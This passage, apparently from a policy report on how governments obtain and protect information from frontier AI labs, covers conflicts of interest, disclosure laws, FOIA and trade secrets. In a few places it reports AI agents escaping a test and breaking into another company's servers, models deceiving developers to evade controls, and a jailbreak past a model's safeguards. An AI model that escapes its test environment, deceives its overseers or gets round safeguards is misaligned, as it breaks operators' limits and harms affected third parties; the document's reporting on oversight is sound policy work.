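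McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Parliament that officials had known of the plan since 31 July and had agreed on safeguards in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA would make sure he could not use its information to the company's advantage.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. In the committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information that ARIA obtains through its funding work. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal (staying out of decisions that affect one's own interests) to resolve. Clifford decided to resign two days later, though he had full permission to stay.

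The government kept him on as chair until 6 November while it looked for a successor. For two months, he was both ARIA's chair and the Anthropic executive responsible for dealing with the British government. The government added further safeguards for this period. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* points out that ARIA licenses Anthropic's technology.

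The information at risk included other people's secrets. ARIA invests in early research, much of it related to AI, and start-ups seeking its money have to explain their ideas before publishing them. If one of those ideas were a cheaper way to train models, Anthropic would be among the companies most interested in it. McDonald does not suggest in the letter that Clifford passed anything on.

The government officials who reviewed the conflict judged in August that it was manageable, and Clifford resigned only after the public and Parliament had heard about it. UK Parliament's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, a later letter to the business secretary, asks whether existing rules are rigorous enough to catch such conflicts before anyone approves an appointment.

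### Pay and length of stay

Labs can outbid governments for almost anyone they want. In 2025, UK AISI advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service. Frontier labs advertised research jobs in London at more than £200,000, plus shares that could be worth more than the salary.

The pay gap in the US is at least as wide. An outside expert on a US government appointment could earn no more than about $163,000 a year in 2025, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Research jobs at labs in San Francisco commonly paid more than $300,000, not counting shares. A lab can close the gap by continuing to pay its employee's salary during a short posting, but the employee then depends on the lab for most of their income while advising the government.

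UK AISI and CAISI do not regularly publish how long their technical staff stay on average, so outsiders can't tell whether low pay is driving people away or mainly making it harder to recruit them. The US programmes give only a maximum stay, which is two years for Tech Force and four years under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and for industry exchanges.

An average would also hide the most important losses. If the person who designed UK AISI's simulated networks left, the institute would still have the software but might struggle to tell whether a model had failed or the test was faulty. Having two people work on each test for several months would reduce that risk, but a small institute like CAISI can rarely spare a second person.

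### Divestment and recusal

Governments use four main safeguards when people move between labs and public jobs: divestment, recusal, confidentiality agreements and cooling-off periods.

Divestment means selling shares or other interests that could affect a person's judgment. Ian Hogarth divested his Anthropic stake after becoming chair of the British AI taskforce in June 2023. Anthropic's value has multiplied since then, so the sale probably cost him a great deal. It ended his financial interest in the company, but he kept the knowledge of AI that was the reason to appoint him.

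Divestment is a lot to ask of somebody who will serve for only a few weeks. Under US ethics rules, a conflict can arise as soon as an employee receives a share award, even if the shares will not belong to the employee for years. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell quickly. Even after divesting, a person may still hope to return to the lab, although US law does recognize a conflict when an official is negotiating for a job with a company.

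Recusal lets a person keep an outside interest but excludes them from decisions that affect it. US criminal law forbids federal employees, including special government employees, from taking a substantial part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their outside employer's. The rule works well for a person with one narrow conflict, but badly when the government has brought in an expert because of where they work.

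Suppose an engineer who maintains OpenAI's filters against biological misuse joins the Strategic Reserve. Criminals find a universal jailbreak, and officials must decide whether to ask OpenAI to take the model offline. The engineer may know within an hour whether a patch would hold. But taking the model offline would cost OpenAI money, so the engineer has to stay out of the discussion.

Officials could call an Anthropic engineer instead. But that engineer would need to study the filters of OpenAI, a direct competitor, and Anthropic might gain customers if the model went offline. OpenAI would have good reason to object, and a cautious ethics lawyer might exclude this engineer too. A university researcher would have fewer conflicts but has probably never seen the filters.

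An agency can sometimes grant a waiver. It can also question the OpenAI engineer as a representative of the company, since recusal only stops the engineer from advising the government. Officials would then get the facts they need, but from someone speaking for OpenAI, perhaps with a company lawyer in the room. They would still need an independent expert to judge the engineer's answers.

Recusal can also exclude someone from so much of a job that the job no longer makes sense. Clifford had to avoid any discussion that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. For the chair of an agency with so much AI-related work, this restriction could cover many of the agency's most important decisions.

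### Confidentiality and cooling-off periods

Confidentiality agreements protect documents better than they protect what people remember. A former lab employee can honour an agreement and still tell a government tester to let a model run for longer before recording a score. Governments often want this kind of help, and it need not reveal any secret.

The same thing can happen in the other direction. Since 2025, UK AISI's testers have attacked both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. A tester who joined OpenAI could take no documents and never mention Anthropic, yet still avoid a design because they had seen it fail at Anthropic. Anthropic would find this very hard to detect or prove. Using the same testers for rival labs makes an institute more skilled, but each departure could then expose several companies' secrets.

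Cooling-off periods deal with this by making people wait before they take a job or lobby their former colleagues. They work well for technical secrets because a weakness in a filter, for example, stops mattering once the lab has fixed it. They work less well for contacts and political knowledge, as the committee's doubts about Sunak suggest.

A long wait would also make public jobs harder to fill. An institute that already pays far less than the labs would have to tell recruits that they could not return to a lab for a year or two after leaving. Paying people while they wait would help, but a year at UK AISI's top salary would cost about £145,000 per person, excluding pension contributions.

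A narrower restriction might provide most of the protection. For example, a tester who had recently examined one lab's safeguards could join a rival but stay off the rival's safeguards team for six months. The new employer would have to enforce this, and it would have the most to gain from ignoring it.

US law already permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part, if the government still has an interest in it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers read this more broadly, and warn staff that if they work on a matter as special government employees, they can't work on it when they return. A lab with equally cautious lawyers might tell its engineers not to volunteer, since a few weeks of government service could keep them off their main project for years.

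## Does compelling disclosure bring out more than asking for it?

Testing agreements, briefings and secondments mostly depend on a lab's consent, but a legal duty to report does not. The United States had such a duty for about a year, and California and the European Union have one now. In June 2026, the US government showed how much it can get from a lab without an AI-specific law.

### The Defense Production Act reports

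President Biden created the US duty on 30 October 2023 by signing the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). It drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start collecting facts from companies that were building, or meant to build, powerful general-purpose models:

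- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of tests in which people attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about them

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The smallest cluster covered could train a model up to the 10²⁶ threshold in under twelve days at its full theoretical speed.

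On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, issued a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified (Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the companies had agreed on categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Officials could therefore have had no way to compare two labs' results on hacking.

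The answers are confidential, and the bureau disclosed little more than that it had collected them, so outsiders can't tell whether a report ever changed a decision. Until NIST finished its guidance on testing, the order's reporting clause required companies to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, hacking or self-replication, but it didn't require them to run any. A lab that hadn't tested for one of these risks therefore had no results to report on it.

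A September 2024 proposal from the bureau would have required companies to file quarterly reports, disclose their plans for the next six months, and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The plans would have given officials more notice than testing before release can. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and, more than seven months after issuing the survey, asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

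The proposal never became a final rule. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The duty had lasted 360 days, counting from the survey.

### State and European duties

Statutes are harder to cancel. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act bind the largest labs today, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU law is written in general terms, so a voluntary Code of Practice spells out how a lab can comply. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the law's requirements another way.

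| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
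| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 72 hours |
| Internal use | A summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | A description in the report on each model | Periodic private reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

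California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An incident report contains the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The report goes to an agency better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, which will need AI specialists to learn much from it.

The EU's AI Office gets more. Under the code, it receives a lab's safety framework and a detailed report on each covered model. The Commission can also demand further documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. No US agency has a comparable power over AI models in general.

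California lets labs remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, as long as they explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. Reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, so labs have less reason to trim them. The European code asks for unredacted documents, except where national security laws that apply to the company require redactions.

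It is too early to judge these laws by their results, partly because legislators kept the reports private. California's emergency office won't start publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027, so outsiders have no official count of what labs have filed. The Commission has had the power to fine model developers for only a few months.

California's definitions of a "critical safety incident" already look like a problem. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury or a death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Nobody is known to have been injured, and the agents were taking a test at the time, though not one meant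 to provoke deception. A lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the attack to California. CAISI's voluntary guidance fits the case much better, because its criterion is whether an agent broke its operator's limits.

The duties on internal use are even looser. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a lab should disclose about it. A lab could truthfully tell the AI Office that its staff use a model for programming and research, which would be almost useless. Charnock and colleagues suggest more exact requirements, such as benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

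### Pressure without a reporting law

On 9 June, a week after the president signed the June 2026 order, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

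The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

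According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic then repeated the Amazon team's work using other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model tested could produce the one working exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check.

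The company and officials spent two weeks reviewing the evidence together. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models.

Anthropic also promised to share more with the government. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and its engineers would work alongside the government's testers. It would tell officials about serious jailbreaks and show them its reports on malicious users before publication. Some of this extended existing work, but together the promises go well beyond what SB 53 requires. However, Anthropic made them just after losing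 its best products for 18 days, and they do not have the force of a statute.

The government had received plenty of information about Fable before the launch, as officials, UK AISI and others had spent weeks testing its safeguards. But the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a new weakness was. Anthropic is now drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how hard it is to discover. With such a scale, officials and Anthropic could at least have debated the weakness's score before the models went offline.

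Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked a US lab in advance to restrict a launch. The preview went to about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and Altman told employees that the government was approving customers one by one. Axios reported that CAISI did more testing and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. A written report can't provide that kind of help. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to making it the default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

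### Licensing in practice

Critics on the left and right call this a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the June 2026 order in practice created an involuntary preapproval regime, and treats the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation. The Center for American Progress says that no single step amounts to a licence, but that the government now in effect sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public can have a model. It warns that an administration could secretly give its own party a new model before an election and deny it to the opposition. This is hypothetical, but unpublished rules would make it hard to detect.

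Transformer accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects to how the government carried it out. The decision on Fable came after the release, was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold, and affected a company already in a dispute with the administration.

The White House denies that it licenses models. An official told Axios about GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The White House repeated the denial in July, when CNBC reported, citing anonymous sources, that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future early releases. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) relays the CNBC report.

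The denial is right about the June 2026 order, which disclaims any mandatory licence, but it does not fit what happened to Anthropic. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models. A licence had therefore been required for 18 days. Lutnick also said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear, because OpenAI agreed to a request and the government issued no order.

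Some companies seem to have preferred the old system. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found people in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation. The 2023 duty required paperwork, but a lab knew what it had to report and did not risk suddenly losing a product. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues, however, that the largest labs may benefit from a discretionary system because they help write its rules and can get privileges that smaller rivals can't.

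### Evaluators inside the labs

A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. In December 2026, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft had one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluators on site would change who first decides what is worth reporting. Under SB 53, the lab decides whether an event counts as an incident, but an evaluator working there could notice the event and ask about it. An evaluator at Anthropic could have told Washington about Mythos on the day staff began using it, about a month before the first reported warning.

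Nuclear plants offer the closest model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally kept at least two resident inspectors at each operating site and limited each inspector to seven years there. They can go almost anywhere an employee can, and the operator is not allowed to announce that they are coming. They watch the control room, attend meetings and read the plant's internal fault reports.

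Inspectors can still miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the cooling water. Deposits from the leak had built up for years while inspectors worked at the site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also let the reactor run about six weeks past the date by which its staff had wanted it shut down for an inspection. The operator later paid $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the commission.

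Large banks have many more examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs. The agency normally replaces the examiner in charge of a large bank every five years. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on complex credit trades run from London. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left information about the trading unit out of its routine reports to the examiners, and that the examiners had been slow to notice the omission.

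In both cases, people on site depended on what the company chose to write down and send them, even though they had the right to ask for more. An evaluator at a lab would need direct access to incident logs and records of training runs, and the skill to interpret them.

The number of evaluators also matters. Placing two at each of six labs would take 12 people, a large share of CAISI's few dozen staff. Placing 65 at each lab would take 390 people, and a government that struggles to hire a handful of frontier AI specialists could not find that many soon.

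Rotating inspectors would be harder at AI labs than at banks or nuclear plants. Regulators rotate inspectors so that they don't grow too friendly with the people they inspect. But an evaluator who moved to OpenAI after three years at Anthropic would know a direct competitor's training methods in detail. Nuclear operators have far fewer such secrets to protect from one another, and many share safety lessons through an industry body. A cooling-off period between labs would help, but the government would then need even more people.

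### Regular reports and candid ones

Compulsion is clearly better at getting every company to answer. In January 2024, Commerce could send its survey to every company it had identified without needing their consent. CAISI did not announce voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until more than two years later. A legal duty to disclose also makes it an offence to withhold information. Without that duty, a lab that leaves an embarrassing incident out of a briefing usually breaks no law, although lying to federal officials can be a crime even when the briefing is voluntary.

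There is some evidence that oversight changes how people work as well as what they document. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit. That research comes from ordinary workplaces, so it is only a rough guide to behaviour at a frontier lab.

The best evidence that legal exposure makes companies less candid comes from cybersecurity. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than sixty interviews with people who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation so that its findings stay confidential in court. Some lawyers tell the investigators not to write a final report, or to leave out their recommendations. The company's engineers then lack a proper account of what went wrong and may never fix it.

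Google, which owns one of the largest frontier labs, provides an example closer to frontier AI. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled in an antitrust case that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The judge was struck by how far Google had gone to avoid creating a paper trail, including by training employees to be careful about what they wrote and letting internal chats delete automatically. The case concerned lawsuits rather than reporting duties, but a lab's lawyers could give the same advice about notes on a model that had escaped its test.

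No comparable study of AI reporting exists yet, and the duties are too new for one. How much they bring out will depend partly on their design. If a lab must report only the dangers it has found, its safest legal course is to look less hard, as the gap in Biden's order shows. A duty to run specified tests and report every result would remove that incentive. Protecting labs that report incidents promptly would also help, though it could let a careless lab avoid responsibility by filing a report.

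Voluntary disclosure does not guarantee candour either, since lawyers and press officers review it too. But a lab that wants a flaw fixed has a reason to volunteer details, and a form required by law would probably not have led to OpenAI's weekly meetings with UK AISI in 2025.

Mandatory disclosure suits facts that a lab can't easily blur with careful wording, such as when a training run starts, how much computing power it uses, which tests the lab ran and how many incidents meet a common definition. A lab will share explanations and half-formed worries more readily when it wants help. If compelled to describe its safety culture, a lab would probably produce a well-written document from which the government learned little.

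Officials also need a way to check what they receive. After AI agents had escaped from their tests, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate serious cases. That power would also give labs less reason to avoid writing things down. To run a model, engineers need automatic logs of what it does, so an investigator could ask for those even if nobody had written a report.

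## What law protects a lab's secrets once a government holds them?

Whether a lab shares information voluntarily or because a law requires it, the government ends up with a record, and in the United States anyone can request a government record. Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model and writes a memo. The memo contains the lab's description of its filters, a note on a new training method, the lab's account of an incident during its own testing, the scores CAISI measured and a staff recommendation about the launch. A journalist asks for a copy.

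### The public-records request

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the agency 20 working days to answer a request, though many answers take longer. The agency can withhold only what fits one of nine exemptions, and it must release the rest if it can separate the two. Exemption 1 would cover the memo if it were classified, but CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. *FOIA Exemption 4 After Argus Leader And The FOIA Improvement Act* (Castellano, 2022) outlines the usual steps. The agency consults the company that supplied the information, and if the agency withholds it, a court can review that decision from scratch. A company that objects to a release can also sue to stop it, in a "reverse FOIA" case.

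Labs rely mostly on Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects trade secrets and commercial or financial information that is "obtained from a person" and is privileged or confidential. Courts read "trade secret" narrowly under this exemption. According to the Department of Justice's guide to it, the secret must relate directly to how a company makes its product. A lab's training method should qualify, but CAISI's scores would not, because they measure performance, and in 2001 an appeals court held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets.

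The rest of the memo has to qualify as confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court redefined "confidential" in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the government how much each shop in the country took in food stamps. Lower courts ordered the government to release the figures because it had not shown that doing so would cause the shops substantial competitive harm, as a 1974 test required. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

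The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises agencies to consider both conditions. An assurance can be a letter, a notice on a website or the agency's long habit of keeping similar records private. But if an agency warns companies that it will publish what they send, the information stops being confidential when they submit it. A lab should therefore get its assurance in writing before it sends anything.

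*Argus Leader* changed more for compulsory reports than for voluntary testing. Since 1992, the federal appeals court in Washington had protected information that companies volunteered and did not normally publish. The harm test applied to information they had to provide, which would have included the reports labs filed under President Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the ruling could make some companies more willing to give the government information.

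Three justices would have kept a milder harm test. Justice Stephen Breyer argued that agencies should withhold information only if disclosure would do more than embarrass its owner, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). FOIA still requires some foreseeable harm under a 2016 amendment, which generally lets agencies withhold information only if they foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York held that for Exemption 4 this means the company's commercial or financial interests.

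The lab's account of its incident is a harder case, because it may be private without being commercial. Courts have treated safety reports from the nuclear industry as commercial because releasing them could affect the power companies' fortunes. But in 2023 the appeals court in Washington held that commercial consequences are not enough and that the information itself must be commercial in nature. An account of a filter that failed in a product on sale would probably meet that standard, but an account of a research model that escaped its test environment might not.

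CAISI's own scores have the least protection, because the government produced them rather than obtaining them from someone else. In 1969, a court in New York ordered the Veterans Administration to release scores from its own tests of hearing aids, partly for this reason. The lab could argue that the scores reveal something about a model it supplied in confidence. Courts protect parts of government documents that would expose a company's information, but it is unclear how they would apply this to AI benchmark scores.

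The staff recommendation falls under Exemption 5, which covers internal advice given before a decision. That exemption protects frank discussion among officials, so the agency can release the advice even if the lab objects. The journalist would probably receive a heavily redacted memo, possibly with the scores left in.

### Research agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement, which federal laboratories use to work with companies, can protect the scores. The law behind these agreements forbids the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner. If the joint work produces results that would have been confidential had the partner supplied them, the laboratory's director may withhold them, even from a FOIA request, for up to five years after they are produced.

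Under such an agreement, CAISI could keep a score from June 2026 secret until June 2031, when the model would be long obsolete. But the director may choose a shorter period or none, so a lab would want the agreement to specify the length.

NIST used agreements of this kind for a large consortium of companies and universities it formed around the institute in 2024. Its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether test results get the same protection under them.

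### Criminal penalties for officials

The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, bars federal employees from disclosing a company's secrets without legal authority, whereas FOIA's exemptions only allow an agency to withhold information. An employee who breaks the law faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Act covers a company's processes, operations and "style of work" as well as its trade secrets. It applies to disclosure "in any manner or to any extent", so an official could break it by describing a lab's training method over dinner.

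Courts have held that the Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 does. Officials must therefore withhold any part of the memo that fits the exemption, unless another law authorises its release.

The Act also applies to company employees posted to an agency under one particular exchange programme, but it does not mention contractors. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, ten of which help to test AI models through the TRAINS taskforce. The contractors' staff have duties under their contracts and can be prosecuted under other laws for stealing a trade secret, but it is less clear that revealing one in a careless remark is a crime.

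Prosecutors rarely use the Act. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from Syracuse University's tracker of federal enforcement, counts two prosecutions in the part of fiscal year 2026 it covers. This could mean that officials seldom disclose business secrets, or that prosecutors seldom find out who disclosed them.

In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the Act but can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information unlawfully. This is the basis of reverse FOIA cases.

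### Compensation for a broken promise

The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it gave to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. Under the law from 1972 to 1978, the agency had to keep such data confidential if the company marked it as a trade secret. Congress then changed the law so that the agency could disclose much of the data and use it to assess rivals' products.

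The court held that a trade secret can be property, and that breaking the government's promise of confidentiality could be a taking that required compensation. The taking claim covered only data that Monsanto had submitted while the promise was in force, because the company had no explicit guarantee for data submitted before 1972 or after the 1978 change. The court also refused to block disclosure in advance, because Monsanto could claim money afterwards.

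A lab that gives officials an algorithmic secret under an explicit legal guarantee would therefore have a good claim if the government later decided to publish it, but the claim would be weak if the lab had only a general expression of goodwill. The ruling deals with disclosures that the law authorises. If an official instead leaks a secret against the rules, the lab would more likely have to sue the government for negligence or for misusing the secret. A drug maker did this after the Food and Drug Administration posted manufacturing details on its website, and in 2005 an appeals court allowed the case to proceed.

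### The June 2026 order

The June 2026 order has one clause on protecting labs' secrets, in the part on access before release. The White House told officials to design a framework that makes the government's access to covered models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Insider risk is the danger that someone with permission to use the model will copy or misuse it. The clause also covers rules on use and non-disclosure, so the framework could forbid an agency from using what it learns for other purposes.

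The order leaves the requirements to the unpublished framework. Ropes & Gray noted in June that the details had yet to be negotiated and advised developers to study them before joining. The framework's reported storage and access rules would address insider risk, but press accounts do not describe what a lab could do if the government broke those rules.

The clause is also limited to access to a covered model. A lab may have to reveal a lot of information before then, when it asks the government whether its model is covered. The provision on that request does not mention confidentiality, and neither does the section that sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share software vulnerabilities. Other laws or the framework may protect this information, but the order does not require that protection.

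A lab could not enforce the clause in court, because the order's final section says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A lab could enforce a separate signed agreement if it was legally binding and the official who signed it had the authority to make it, though the usual remedy would be money.

The clause could still help a lab indirectly. A court deciding whether the journalist can have a memo about a covered model might treat the clause as an assurance of privacy under *Argus Leader*. It would be weaker support for a claim under *Monsanto*, which depended on an explicit guarantee in a statute.

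### The cyber-threat sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can give labs stronger protection when they share signs of a cyberattack, or ways to defend against one, with the government or other companies. The law shields companies that share this information from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It also exempts the information from FOIA and restricts how regulators can use it, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*. Sharing the information does not waive legal privileges, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

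The law's definition of threat information includes security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating security controls. A flaw that Mythos found in a web browser would easily qualify. A way past a filter against biological misuse might not, because the filter isn't there to protect a computer system. Benchmark scores and training methods usually fall outside the law. Michael Daniel, who leads an industry group for sharing threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to add terms for newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

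Companies can't count on CISA 2015 lasting. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since kept it going with short extensions. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that the extension signed on 3 February 2026 applied retroactively to the original expiry date. The latest extension runs out on 11 December 2026. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not support a long renewal without new limits on how officials can press social media companies to remove posts.

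At the end of November, another short extension looked likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that lawmakers expected a stopgap funding bill lasting until February or March, and earlier stopgaps have also extended the law. If the law lapses, information that companies shared beforehand stays protected, but a lab that reported a flaw afterwards, on 12 December for example, might have no protection unless Congress again made the renewal retroactive. Daniel has seen little change among companies that already share, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new ones from starting.

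### Europe, Britain and California

The EU's AI Act has a general confidentiality rule, Article 78, which binds the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law. Britain relies on exemptions in its Freedom of Information Act 2000. California wrote an exemption from its public-records law into SB 53.

| | EU Article 78 | British exemptions | California SB 53 |
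|---|---|---|---|
| What they protect | Information that authorities obtain in their work, including trade secrets and source code | Information given in confidence, trade secrets, and anything whose release would harm commercial interests | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk assessments and employees' reports |
| The government's own test results | Probably protected | Protected if release would harm the lab's commercial interests | Not mentioned |
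| Public-interest override | Possible under the EU's separate law on access to documents | Yes for trade secrets and commercial harm | None in the exemption |
| Limits on collecting and keeping data | Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it | None in this Act | None in the exemption |

Of the three, only Article 78 reduces the amount of secret material a government holds. US federal law does nearly the opposite, requiring agencies to keep official records until an approved schedule allows their destruction. A filter description that CAISI received in 2025 could still be in its files years after the lab replaced the filter.

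British law would protect CAISI's scores better than Exemption 4 does, because the British exemption for commercial information depends on the harm from release, not on who produced the information. But the government would also have to show that the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and it could fail to show this for a finding that a popular product was dangerous. This test does not apply to information from or about the intelligence agencies, so a memo that UK AISI wrote with GCHQ would be much harder to obtain.

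### Courts, legislators and other agencies

Public-records exemptions let a government refuse a journalist's request for a lab's memo, but they don't block demands made in a lawsuit. Someone who sues the lab can demand relevant documents from it and subpoena the government. Trade secrets have no absolute protection in US lawsuits. A judge can limit who reads a document, for instance to outside lawyers and experts, but each reader adds to the risk of a leak. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that vulnerability data a company gives to the new federal clearinghouse could later be subpoenaed.

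FOIA expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. A committee can promise to keep a lab's information private, but the Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court held the next year that he could not be prosecuted for it. A member could disclose a lab's training method at a hearing with the same immunity. California's emergency office may also pass incident reports to legislators, other state agencies and the federal government. It must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets first but does not need the lab's permission.

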